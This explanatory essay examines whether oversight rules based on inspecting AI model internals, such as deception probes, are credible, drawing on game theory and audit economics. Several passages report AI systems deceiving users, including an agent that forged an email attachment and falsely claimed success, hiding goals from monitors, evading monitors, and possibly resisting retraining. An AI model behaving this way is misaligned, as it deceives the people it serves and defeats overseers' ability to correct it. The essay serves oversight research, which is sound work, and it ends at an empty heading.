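# Credible commitment to AI oversight rules when overseers can inspect model internals

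## What a rule on a model's internal state is, and what makes it credible

Most oversight of AI models relies on testers who give a model questions and tasks and judge its responses. Under an internal-state rule, the consequence depends at least partly on what inspection finds inside the model. For example, a developer might adopt the rule "if inspection shows that the model intends to deceive, we do not release it". Few people have written about whether anyone would believe such a rule. The relevant theory comes mostly from economics, which has a much older literature on promises that people later wish to break.

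Suppose a developer writes that rule in the spring, when no model is near release. By November, its finished model has passed its behavioural tests, customers have signed contracts, and a rival plans to launch the same month. Then the safety staff report that in some test conversations the model's internal activity resembles activity seen in earlier cases of deception. Their tool has raised false alarms before, and retraining would take weeks and might not remove whatever the tool picked up. Everyone who meets to discuss the report still approves of the rule in general but would rather not apply it to this model. Anyone relying on the rule has to judge in advance whether the developer will apply it in a case like this.

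The reason to accept this trouble is that behavioural testing has a limit. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model which hides an aim during evaluation leaves the same record as a model which never had it, so clean test results cannot establish that the aim is absent. They confine the argument to high-consequence properties such as hidden objectives, and accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for things like demographic bias. They also concede that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, is not yet mature enough to close the gap. Whoever chooses the rule's condition therefore has to consider how much a reading can establish. Uncertainty about a reading can also become an excuse for not applying the rule, because outsiders cannot tell honest doubt from convenient doubt.

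### Who promises what to whom

The three parties that matter are the model, the developer that trains it, and an outside overseer, such as an evaluator or a regulator. The developer's own safety staff also act as overseers when they inspect the model and apply the rule, in which case the same company both made the promise and enforces it.

A developer can promise a model, "If we find this, we will retrain you." This idea requires that information about the rule reaches the model, through training or instructions, and that the model's behaviour varies with what it predicts will follow, whether or not it has beliefs in the human sense.

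The developer can promise the public that it will not release a model if it finds a particular internal state, or that it will not train on its readings of the model's internals. The second promise is needed because rewarding a model for clean readings might teach it to look clean while it continues to misbehave. This promise is also harder for outsiders to check, because they can see whether a model was released but not what went into its training.

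The overseer also makes a promise to the developer about how it will use what it is shown. Agreements from late 2026 give an idea of what this promise can include. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing the company's alignment evaluations. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic agreed to different terms with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require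 narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Companies want limits on publication because the information an evaluator needs to judge a risk can also be a trade secret.

### What the overseer can see

An overseer can enforce an internal-state rule only as far as its access to the model allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts that access into three levels. With behavioural or black-box access, evaluators send the model inputs and examine its outputs. Partial or grey-box access adds some internals, such as the activity of individual neurons or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access covers the model itself, both its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes from the weights for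 a particular input). Most current outside evaluations have black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

The terms for levels of access to a model are not settled. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the access of a firm that deploys someone else's model and has the logs, prompts and tool-use records, but none of the internals. An overseer with only that access could not apply a rule on the model's internal state. It is better for a rule to list what the overseer may inspect than to rely on a term like "grey-box".

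"Employee-like" access, the phrase companies used in 2026, describes how much of the company an evaluator can see. METR's six staff at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but NDTV lists model architecture among the things off limits to them.

*AI Forensics* takes the model's owner as the typical white-box investigator, and a regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical black-box one. This makes enforcement awkward, because the party with the best view of the model is usually also the one that loses most by holding the model back. Outside specialists can narrow the gap in access, but they don't always work on the public's behalf. OpenAI has brought in Goodfire, an interpretability company, to analyse model internals, but under the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat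 Embeds Good Evaluators*, the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

With access to activations, an overseer can use a probe, a simple classifier that detects whether a given concept is present. To build one, researchers record a model's activations in examples whose answer they know, such as conversations in which it lied and conversations in which it did not, and use them to fit a set of coefficients. The probe multiplies each activation by its coefficient, adds up the results, and flags deception when the sum passes a threshold. The builders choose the threshold, which sets the balance between missed cases and false alarms. The probe detects a pattern that went along with lying in the examples, which is not quite the "intent" named in a rule. It can still show things that outputs do not. Seth and Sankarapu recount a finding that probes on reasoning models detected an internal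 tendency to refuse a request. The tendency dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, before the model produced its answer, and an observer of the output could not have seen the drop.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. Overseers use it as a record of the model's thinking because reading it takes no special tools, though it is not internal activity. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes the model's internal computation, the reasoning text and the outside monitor that reads it, and treats each link between them as limited in its own way. The text may misrepresent the computation, and the monitor may miss what matters even when the text is accurate enough. Evaluators may also have to negotiate access to the raw text, as Transluce did. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards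 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month assessment at OpenAI that will examine, among other things, whether overseers could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its own safeguards.

Overseers can also question the model directly, although the explanations models give after the fact are often unfaithful. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an attempt to improve on this by training a model to answer questions about itself, with rewards for answers that match its actual behaviour. Other models trained on the same data were substantially worse at answering questions about that model, which the researchers attribute to the first model's privileged access to its own internals.

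### Credibility and time-consistency

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it becomes impossible or carries a penalty. A commitment is credible when others believe that its maker will follow through. Economists call a rule time-consistent if carrying it out is still in the rule-maker's interest when the time comes. A commitment device is an arrangement that prevents someone from breaking a promise, penalizes them for breaking it, or makes the breach visible.

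For example, suppose a teacher announces that late essays get no mark, and one of the best students hands one in twenty minutes after the midnight deadline. A zero would hurt the class results and bring a phone call from the parents, so the teacher would rather mark it. The rule is therefore not time-consistent, and students who realize this don't take the deadline seriously. If the school's upload page closes at midnight and the teacher cannot reopen it, the page is a commitment device that makes the rule credible, even though the teacher's preferences haven't changed.

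The same test can be applied to the release rule with numbers. Let *p* be the probability, given the reading, that the model is deceptive, *H* the developer's own loss from releasing a deceptive model, and *C* the cost of holding the model back. The developer gains by holding back only if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.3, *H* is $400 million and *C* is $150 million. The developer's expected loss from release is $120 million, which is less than the cost of holding back, so it releases the model. If the total damage to society would be $2 billion, society's expected loss is $600 million, and the public would want the model held back. The rule would then serve the public but be time-inconsistent, because the developer that wrote it would gain by breaking it. A penalty of more than $30 million, if certain to be imposed, would make the developer hold back.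 A more informative reading could also make the rule credible without any penalty, since at *p* = 0.9 the developer's expected loss from release rises to $360 million.

OpenAI's promise of outside access shows how a pledge can change by the time it falls due. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. The programme the company announced in November was narrower. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen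 the relationships. It plans a broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027, so the pledge may be late rather than broken. The visible consequence of the delay has so far been criticism, which does little to bind a company that wants to release a model.

Stronger commitment devices also make mistakes harder to undo. Hammond and colleagues argue that the power to commit, if used carefully, generally helps whoever has it, but they warn about rigid and mistaken commitments. Their example is Perimeter, the Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership were incapacitated, which left little chance to override it once triggered. A false alarm under a release rule does far less harm, since it only keeps a safe model from being released. But a developer that expects false alarms has a legitimate reason to keep a way to override the rule, and this makes its commitment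 hard to believe.

### Surplus information

An overseer that can bind itself to a rule should want to see as much as possible, leaving aside the cost of inspection and the risk of leaks. With more information, it can still follow any rule it could have followed with less, by ignoring the rest. Seeing more therefore only adds to the rules it can choose from, and adding options cannot make the best one worse. This argument does not depend on anything specific to AI.

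An overseer that cannot bind itself will do whatever looks best given everything it knows, and others can predict this. Suppose the teacher's students send messages explaining why they are late. A teacher who cannot hold to the deadline will eventually read about an illness in the family and make an exception. Once the class knows this, more messages will arrive, and some will be false. That teacher might do better not to read the messages at all, while a teacher who can hold to the deadline can safely read them all.

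Much the same can happen with the promise "we do not train on these readings". Staff who know which conversations set off a deception probe could use that information to train the model. If the model keeps misbehaving and the launch is close, doing so will look sensible. Staff who can bind themselves to the promise can keep the readings and leave them out of training. Otherwise, outsiders have a reason to doubt the promise as soon as the readings exist. Economists have formal models in which extra information leaves its holder worse off.

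The overseer's promise to the developer has the same weakness. An evaluator who finds something alarming will find it hard not to act on it, and a developer who foresees this may show less. Some of Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI are consistent with this explanation. Its assessors must involve the company before having any substantive conversation with an employee who lacks prior approval. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI attests to it or they establish it independently. Protecting trade secrets would explain these terms equally well, so they are weak evidence.

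Seeing inside the other party can also reduce the need for binding promises. *Open Problems*, a list of research questions on the limits of evaluation, asks when the ability to simulate another player lowers the commitment power that cooperation requires. Simulation is known to help in trust games, where one player hands something over and the other can return the favour or keep everything, because the first player can check in advance what the other will do. It does not help in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, or in games where cooperation depends on privacy. No general theory yet covers all these cases, and a probe reading is much cruder than a full simulation.

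The Alignment Project, a research fund at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes commitment and observability among its open questions. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks how much of an AI agent's workings other agents, or a person, would have to see before cooperation becomes more likely and collusion less so. It focuses on commitments by the AIs, which might make their promises believable by sharing code or chains of thought. It also asks whether subgame-perfect equilibrium, which assumes that every player does what is best for itself at each point in the game, is too narrow a concept for such agents. That assumption also describes an overseer who cannot bind itself, but the agenda does not list the overseer's own power to commit as a separate question.

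UK AISI also notes that most of the economic literature assumes the party supplying information has fixed preferences, whereas training can change an AI's preferences. An AI aware of this may want to avoid the change. A developer that carries out the threat "if we find this, we retrain you" changes the preferences of the AI it threatened, so results that assume fixed preferences need checking before anyone applies them to that threat.

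## Choosing a condition that inspection can establish

A promise not to release a model that "intends to deceive" does little to constrain a developer if nobody can say what those words refer to. Two competent inspectors could examine the same model and disagree, and the developer could go with whichever finding let it launch on schedule. To prevent this, the condition has to describe a well-defined state that a tool can detect at known error rates, and a third party has to be able to repeat the measurement and get the same result.

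### Whether "intends to deceive" names anything in a network

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes simpler behaviour that also misleads, such as that of a stick insect, whose shape fools predators. A dog that only wants to play in the garden may whine at the door because whining has worked before, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, is thinking about the opponent's beliefs and would play differently against a different opponent. To tell a habit from a plan, one has to vary the circumstances. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, the whining is probably a habit.

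The same ambiguity arises with models. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in its written summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of the disfavoured nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have learned to write harshly about some groups by reflex. Smith and colleagues expect it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow. A release rule that depends on intent would treat the two cases differently, although the rejected applicants would be equally badly off in both.

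Clear examples of intent are also hard to collect. Chat models are mostly honest by default, so researchers tend to put them in fictional scenarios that call for deception. A model that lies in such a scenario may only be playing a role. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so that its false answer is sincere. Smith and colleagues find the role-play problem in MASK, an honesty benchmark that xAI uses in its risk management framework. They conclude that questions about a model's beliefs and goals are difficult to settle at best, and may have no settled answer for current models. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that even an overseer who could observe an agent's internal states might not be able to infer its intent reliably.

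A rule can avoid much of this trouble by requiring proof of something less than intent. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for "knowing falsehoods", which are statements a model makes while believing them to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence of what the model believes. The conversation may contain clear proof, such as a tool result the model has just read. The model may give the true answer once researchers remove the pressure to lie. Or it may have done well in training that required it to absorb the fact. This definition excludes true but misleading statements, so a rule that used it would not cover a model that deceives by selecting which true facts to state.

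The condition can go further and make almost no reference to what the model believes. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares what an AI agent tells its user with the record of what the agent saw and did. In one task, the agent had to forward an email containing a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem. Another wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed it, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. Anyone with the record can check whether an agent's report matches it, without access to the model's internals. Inspection is more useful where no record can settle the question, as when a model denies having a hidden goal, because a lying model and a truthful one can give the same denial.

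### How accurate the detectors are

The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). To train one probe, the researchers placed the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, then fitted a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. They trained another on short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive. In the main result, a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while raising false alarms on 1% of honest ones.

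In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated this work at UK AISI and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the catch rate to 73.2%. Seth and Sankarapu had cited the uncorrected range, 95–99%, as evidence that such methods were ready for audits. An overseer who wrote a rule around the published figure would have expected to miss one deceptive response in 25 but would have missed more than one in four. Cooney et al. were able to find the error because the original team had released its code for others to run.

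Many papers instead report the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still catch few cases at the strict thresholds that a rule would need. Zhang and colleagues report a probe for false claims with an AUROC of 0.979 that caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false alarm rate and 56.8% at 2%. Their probe had a harder task than most because it read the activations of a second model replaying the transcripts rather than those of the agent that made the claims.

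A probe may also have learned to track something other than truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a model for 7 + 6, told it to answer in square brackets, and gave the probes two answers to rate, "(13)" and "[11]". In tests of this kind, all but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the correctly formatted false answer as more truthful, which suggests they were partly tracking obedience. The researchers also had models play characters such as flat-earthers. One of the Goldowsky-Dill probes separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.862 when only the false answers followed the character's instructions, and 0.438 when both did. A new probe, trained on examples where the instruction conflicts with the truth, scored 0.976 on the same test. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, and von Klinski and colleagues expect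 that other confusions remain.

Narrower conditions seem to allow better inspection tools. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. Picking a single best probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to particular kinds improved it by up to 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit because it comes from choosing the best match after seeing the results. Still, a rule about denying a hidden goal can probably rely on a better probe than a rule about deception in general.

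Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on models that had learned to lie in training, since these are closer to the case a release rule is meant for. They trained 13 models that reason about a hidden behaviour in their chain of thought but deny it when asked. One uses feminine forms when it translates a user's sentence into French, then claims not to know the user's gender. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. The probes and a detector that used output probabilities scored 0.81–0.85 when the underlying models were prompted to lie, but only 0.50–0.65 on the trained liars, where 0.5 is guessing. A language model that read the trained liars' chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

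Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better with larger probes and about 153,000 training transcripts. To monitor an agent, they added a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which some agents pursue a hidden side task, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a 1% false alarm rate, where a probe on one large model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspect steps than the comparison monitor. However, the researchers set each threshold on the test data, which an overseer facing a new model cannot do.

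They also tested eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. A simpler measure, the model's probabilities of admitting and denying the goal, had about the same median AUROC, so an overseer without white-box access could have obtained much of this signal.

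Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. With enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with a 2% false alarm rate. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in this role. An overseer who inspected the model only in this role would miss its deception of enterprise customers, so the condition should state the roles and settings in which inspection takes place.

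Overseers who instead rely on the chain of thought risk losing it as a source of information. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI and Anthropic of several incidents in which developers accidentally put training pressure on the reasoning text. They also point to models' growing ability to do without written reasoning. A rule that depends on this text should state what happens if the text stops being informative. Otherwise no reading will meet the condition, and the rule will lapse without anyone having broken it.

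### What a flag says about the model

Suppose that 1% of models are deceptive and a tool catches 90% of them, with false alarms on 5% of honest models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are deceptive, and the tool flags 90 of these. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models are deceptive, or about 15%. If the false-alarm rate were 0.5%, the tool would flag about 50 honest models, and 65% of flagged models would be deceptive. Improving the catch rate would help much less, since catching every deceptive model while keeping the 5% false-alarm rate would raise the share only from 15% to 17%.

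This difference can determine whether a rule is time-consistent. The developer in the earlier example loses $400 million if it releases a deceptive model and $150 million if it holds a model back, so holding back is better only if the probability of deception is above 37.5%. After a flag from the tool with a 5% false alarm rate, the expected loss from release is about $62 million, so the developer would rather release. If the false alarm rate is 0.5%, that loss rises to about $258 million, and holding back is in the developer's own interest, provided that it acts on the reading.

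The 1% is an assumption, and people will disagree about it because nobody knows how many frontier models are deceptive. If 10% were, a flag from the tool with 5% false alarms would mean a 67% probability of deception. If the rule's condition is "if the model is probably deceptive", people are therefore likely to argue about the starting figure after a flag, when overseers need to decide what to do. It is better to have that argument when choosing the threshold, and then write the threshold into the rule.

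Published false-alarm rates also usually refer to single responses or actions, while a release decision concerns a whole model. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an overseer who reads 1,000 conversations with an honest model should expect about ten flags. A rule that allowed none would block almost every honest model. The rule could instead block release only if the tool flags more than, say, 25 of the 1,000 conversations, which would almost never happen with an honest model if the errors were independent. But the errors may be correlated. For example, a deception probe that also responds to disobedience would raise many false alarms on an honest model that is bad at following instructions.

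### Clean readings and outside checks

An inspection that finds no problem is harder to use than one that finds a problem. Seth and Sankarapu want any claim that a model has no hidden objectives to be backed by evidence from inside the model. They call an assurance "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the claim. Laws can lead to fragile assurances. According to Seth and Sankarapu, California's vetoed bill SB-1047 would have required third parties to assess safety, and its replacement, SB-53, kept the claims about catastrophic risk without that requirement.

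They also describe a shift at Google DeepMind, citing work by Neel Nanda and others, from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to a more pragmatic use of interpretability. On the pragmatic view, interpretability is one useful signal alongside chain-of-thought monitoring and tests that tempt a model to misbehave, but it will not reliably find deceptive AI. A capable deceiver could tell its testers whatever they want to hear. Faking its internal activity looks harder, but that does not make inspection reliable. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and the tools that try to separate them make errors even when the model is hiding nothing. It is also hard to be confident that any complex system lacks some property in situations nobody has tried.

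These positions overlap, since Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability could produce fragile assurance of its own and call this the strongest objection to their proposal. The positions differ on how reliable internal evidence might eventually become. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors add something to a wider set of auditing tools, from a strong hope, that they support confident claims about what a model believes. A rule that stops a release when the detector raises a flag needs only the weak hope, while a rule that treats a clean reading as proof of honesty needs the strong one, which Cooney and colleagues consider well out of reach for current methods. A rule-writer should therefore let a flag stop a release but not let a clean reading override other evidence of danger.

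Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot for outside checks in which the developer makes a claim that a verifier can test on data the verifier controls. The developer supports the claim with a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the network to see whether the behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body sets minimum results in advance. The verifier then repeats the work inside a secure computing environment that keeps the weights sealed, and publishes the outcome even if the check fails. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and smaller versions of the disabling experiment are feasible today for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set of checks is not yet feasible for the largest models.

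They require the probe to reach an AUROC of at least 0.95. Zhang and colleagues' probe would have met that requirement with an AUROC of 0.979, even though it missed four out of five false claims at a 1% false-alarm rate. Requiring a minimum catch rate at a stated false-alarm rate would be safer.

### Deterrence and repeated readings

Inspection can also deter misconduct. Rauba and colleagues borrow two terms from economics: adverse selection, where an agent hides what it is like before deployment, and moral hazard, where it hides what it does afterwards. Screening addresses adverse selection, and penalties can address moral hazard if the agent responds to expected consequences. The agent might be a model, or a developer tempted to skip a safeguard. In the simplest case, a rule deters misconduct if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. If the gain is 10 and the penalty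 is 50, the chance of detection has to be above 20%.

That calculation assumes that honest agents are never penalized. If false alarms also lead to penalties, agents are deterred only by how much misbehaving raises their chance of a penalty. The condition becomes (*d* − *f*) × *L* > *g*, where *d* is the chance of detection, *f* is the chance of a false alarm, *L* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from misbehaving.

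Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, applies the idea to an AI agent that an overseer monitors repeatedly. The overseer reviews a block of *n* tasks and restricts the agent if a certain reading turns up in any of them. If each reading independently catches misconduct with probability *d*, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*, which rises with *n*. But the penalty comes only at the end of the block, so Liu multiplies the penalty by δ^*n*, where δ is below 1 because later losses count for less.

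Liu's condition leaves out false alarms, and in the paper's own example they undo the result. The example has two possible readings and two kinds of misconduct, here A and B. Liu's wording makes the second reading the trigger, but the printed formulas fit the first, which gives these chances of restriction:

| Readings in the block | Honest agent | Misconduct A | Misconduct B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 73% |
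| 2 | 75% | 64% | 93% |
| 5 | 97% | 92% | 99.9% |

An agent that commits misconduct A is less likely to be restricted than an honest one, so no penalty deters A, and a larger penalty makes it more attractive. Committing misconduct B raises the risk of restriction by 23 percentage points with one reading, but by only 3 with five.

Repetition works better when false alarms are rare. If a tool detects misconduct 30% of the time and raises false alarms 1% of the time, and δ is 0.95, one reading deters gains of up to 28% of the penalty. Five independent readings deter gains of up to 61%. Beyond five, the added delay weakens deterrence more than the extra readings strengthen it. However, readings from the same probe may all miss the same misconduct. Further readings of the cloud-provider model in its free-customer role would add very little.

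Liu's main result is about comparing monitoring tools. One tool is better than another for every decision only if adding noise to the first tool's readings could reproduce the second's. Economists call this Blackwell dominance. In Liu's example, a sharp tool gives reading 1 for 50% of honest agents, 20% of those committing misconduct A and 80% of those committing B. For a blunt tool, the figures are 50%, 40% and 73%. The sharp tool separates each kind of misconduct from honesty more clearly, but Liu proves that it does not dominate the blunt one, however many readings the overseer takes.

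Suppose that the three types of agent are equally likely, and that the overseer gains 2 by letting an honest agent continue and 1 by auditing a dishonest one. With the sharp tool, misconduct A and B push the reading in opposite directions by the same amount, so the overseer can't learn anything from a single reading about whether the agent is honest. The overseer's expected payoff is 0.67, the same as with no tool, while the blunt tool raises it to 0.71. With two independent readings, the sharp tool does better, with a payoff of 0.79 compared with 0.73 for the blunt one, because two matching readings suggest misconduct of one kind or the other. These results come from an abstract model of monitoring, not measurements of real probes, but they show why an overseer should settle the number of readings before choosing the tool.

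## Testing whether the overseer will inspect and act

Even if inspectors can measure the condition a rule depends on, the rule can fail in two ways, and anyone judging it needs to test for both. The overseer may never inspect the model, or it may inspect, find the condition, and allow the release anyway. Economists have studied the failure to inspect mostly through tax audits, where an agency threatens to check returns but would rather save the expense. The failure to act comes after the overseer has found the condition, when it would have to give up something valuable to enforce the rule.

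### Whether the overseer will inspect

Suppose a developer has agreed to retrain any model that shows signs of a hidden goal. If the developer skips the retraining, it gains 1 if nobody notices and loses 4 if the overseer finds out. The overseer loses 2 by inspecting, but an inspection always reveals the violation in time to prevent a harm of 20. These numbers are illustrative, and a real inspection tool would make mistakes.

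The developer skips the retraining if it expects no inspection and complies if it expects one every time. But if it always complies, the overseer keeps spending 2 to find nothing and would rather stop. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act unpredictably, in a Nash equilibrium where neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Let *q* be the chance of an inspection and *v* the chance of a violation. The developer is indifferent between complying and violating when (1 − *q*) × 1 = *q* × 4, which makes *q* 20%. The overseer is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when *v* × 20 = 2, which makes *v* 10%.

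The overseer therefore loses an average of 2 per model, 0.4 from inspections and 1.6 from harm caused by violations it misses (10% × 80% × 20). If it could commit to inspecting slightly more than 20% of models, it would deter every violation and lose only about 0.4. The whole reduction would come from preventing harm, since it would inspect about as often as before. But it would have to keep inspecting even when it no longer expected to find violations.

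| | Chance of inspection | Chance of violation | Overseer's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| No commitment, penalty raised from 4 to 9 | 10% | 10% | 2 |
| No commitment, inspection cost cut from 2 to 0.5 | 20% | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| Commitment | just over 20% | 0% | about 0.4 |
| Commitment, inspection cost cut from 2 to 0.5 | just over 20% | 0% | about 0.1 |

Raising the penalty does not reduce violations here. A higher penalty deters the developer with less inspection, so the overseer inspects less, and violations stay at the level where inspecting is just worth the cost. Cheaper inspection reduces violations from 10% to 2.5%, because the overseer then has a reason to inspect even when violations are rare. It also reduces the loss from being unable to commit from about 1.6 to about 0.4. Making interpretability tools cheaper to run may therefore do more for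 a rule's credibility than raising the penalty.

In *The Tax Compliance Game* (1986), Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde modeled the US tax authority's audits as a game of this kind. Most earlier work had treated the chance of an audit as fixed. Two of them had previously written a model in which the agency announces an audit policy before the returns arrive and keeps to it. They came to see that assumption as a weakness, since the agency would usually want to depart from the policy once it had the returns, and taxpayers would foresee this and ignore the announcement. The new model ruled out such "empty threats".

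In that model, people with high incomes decide whether to report low ones, and the agency decides how many low reports to audit. An audit is worth its cost only if the share of low reports that are false exceeds that cost divided by the extra tax and fine the agency would recover from a false report. If the tax and fine come to $10,000 and the audit costs $1,000, more than 10% of low reports must be false. When audits become more expensive, evasion rises, but the chance that the agency audits any given low report stays the same, as in the example above.

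Heavier fines do reduce evasion in their model, because the agency counts the fines as revenue and so has more reason to audit. In the example above, the overseer gained nothing from the penalty. If it received the developer's penalty of 4, each violation it caught would be worth 24 instead of 20, and violations would fall from 10% to about 8.3%. But an overseer that keeps the penalties also profits from false alarms.

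Graetz and colleagues also include taxpayers who are honest regardless of incentives. If too few taxpayers are willing to cheat, the agency never audits, and those few all cheat. The same would happen in the overseer example if only 5% of developers would ever skip the retraining. The expected harm from never inspecting would be 5% × 20 = 1 per model, less than the inspection cost of 2, so that 5% could violate safely. If 1% of models are deceptive, as assumed earlier, an inspection that costs 2 is worthwhile only if the harm from a deceptive model exceeds 200. Rules against rare but very harmful behavior may therefore need a fixed inspection schedule more than rules against common misconduct do.

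When the tax agency cannot do all the audits it wants, a cheater's chance of being audited falls as more taxpayers cheat. A small inspection team could face the same problem if several developers launched models in the same month.

The number of inspections an overseer carries out can be a misleading measure of its commitment. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studies contracts that must give one party a reason to comply and the principal (the party that sets the terms) a reason to audit. In this model, audits are more likely when the principal cannot commit to auditing than when it can. An overseer that inspects often may therefore be one whose threats do not deter much.

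One remedy is to delegate inspection to someone with different incentives. In Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), *Delegation as Commitment*, a government can make binding promises only about the totals of its audit policy, because outsiders cannot verify in detail how it spends the audit budget. If it hands audit policy to a manager and pays the manager according to those totals, it can still do as well as a government with full powers of commitment. A regulator could similarly fund an inspection office on condition that it examines a fifth of all new models. Outsiders would then only have to count inspections, without judging whether each one was worthwhile.

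The office also has to be hard to influence. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, model an auditor who can collude with the party under audit. If the auditor's independence is easily compromised and nobody can commit to auditing, the auditor can be useless, and even very high penalties for fraud do not make auditing worthwhile. They use this result to explain the demand for independent external auditors. The result also gives reason to doubt a rule that leaves inspection to staff whose careers depend on the launch.

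The order of the tests also matters. *Auditing versus monitoring and the role of commitment* compares a principal who decides how hard to check after seeing the outcome with one who checks beforehand. Waiting provides more information, so it is better for a principal who can commit. A principal who cannot commit does better to check beforehand if good effort by the other side is valuable enough. An overseer who has just seen clean behavioural results will be tempted to skip the internal inspection, even though a model that hides its aims would produce the same results. It is safer to schedule the inspection before those results come in.

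### Whether the overseer will act on a flag

In the inspection game, a developer caught violating the rules was always penalized. In practice, somebody has to decide to impose the penalty. Suppose the tool has flagged a model whose release is worth 100 to the decision-maker. Shelving it is the better choice only if the probability of deception times the harm from releasing a deceptive model exceeds 100. With the tool that gave 5% false alarms, a flag meant a probability of about 15%, so the harm has to exceed 650. With 0.5% false alarms, the probability was about 65%, so the harm has to exceed only 155.

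As in the earlier release example, only the harm that falls on the decision-maker counts. Someone judging the rule can make this calculation before the tool flags anything, using its published error rates and a rough estimate of what the launch is worth.

Inspection also deters less when the overseer fails to act on what it finds. If the overseer in the earlier game acted on only half of the violations it found, it would have to inspect more than 40% of models to deter all violations, and the cost of a committed policy would double to about 0.8. If it acted on fewer than one in five, even inspecting every model would not deter them all. Without commitment, acting on only half of the violations it found would raise the violation rate to 20%, because each inspection would prevent half as much harm and the overseer would inspect only when violations were twice as common.

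### Evidence that a developer can withhold but not forge

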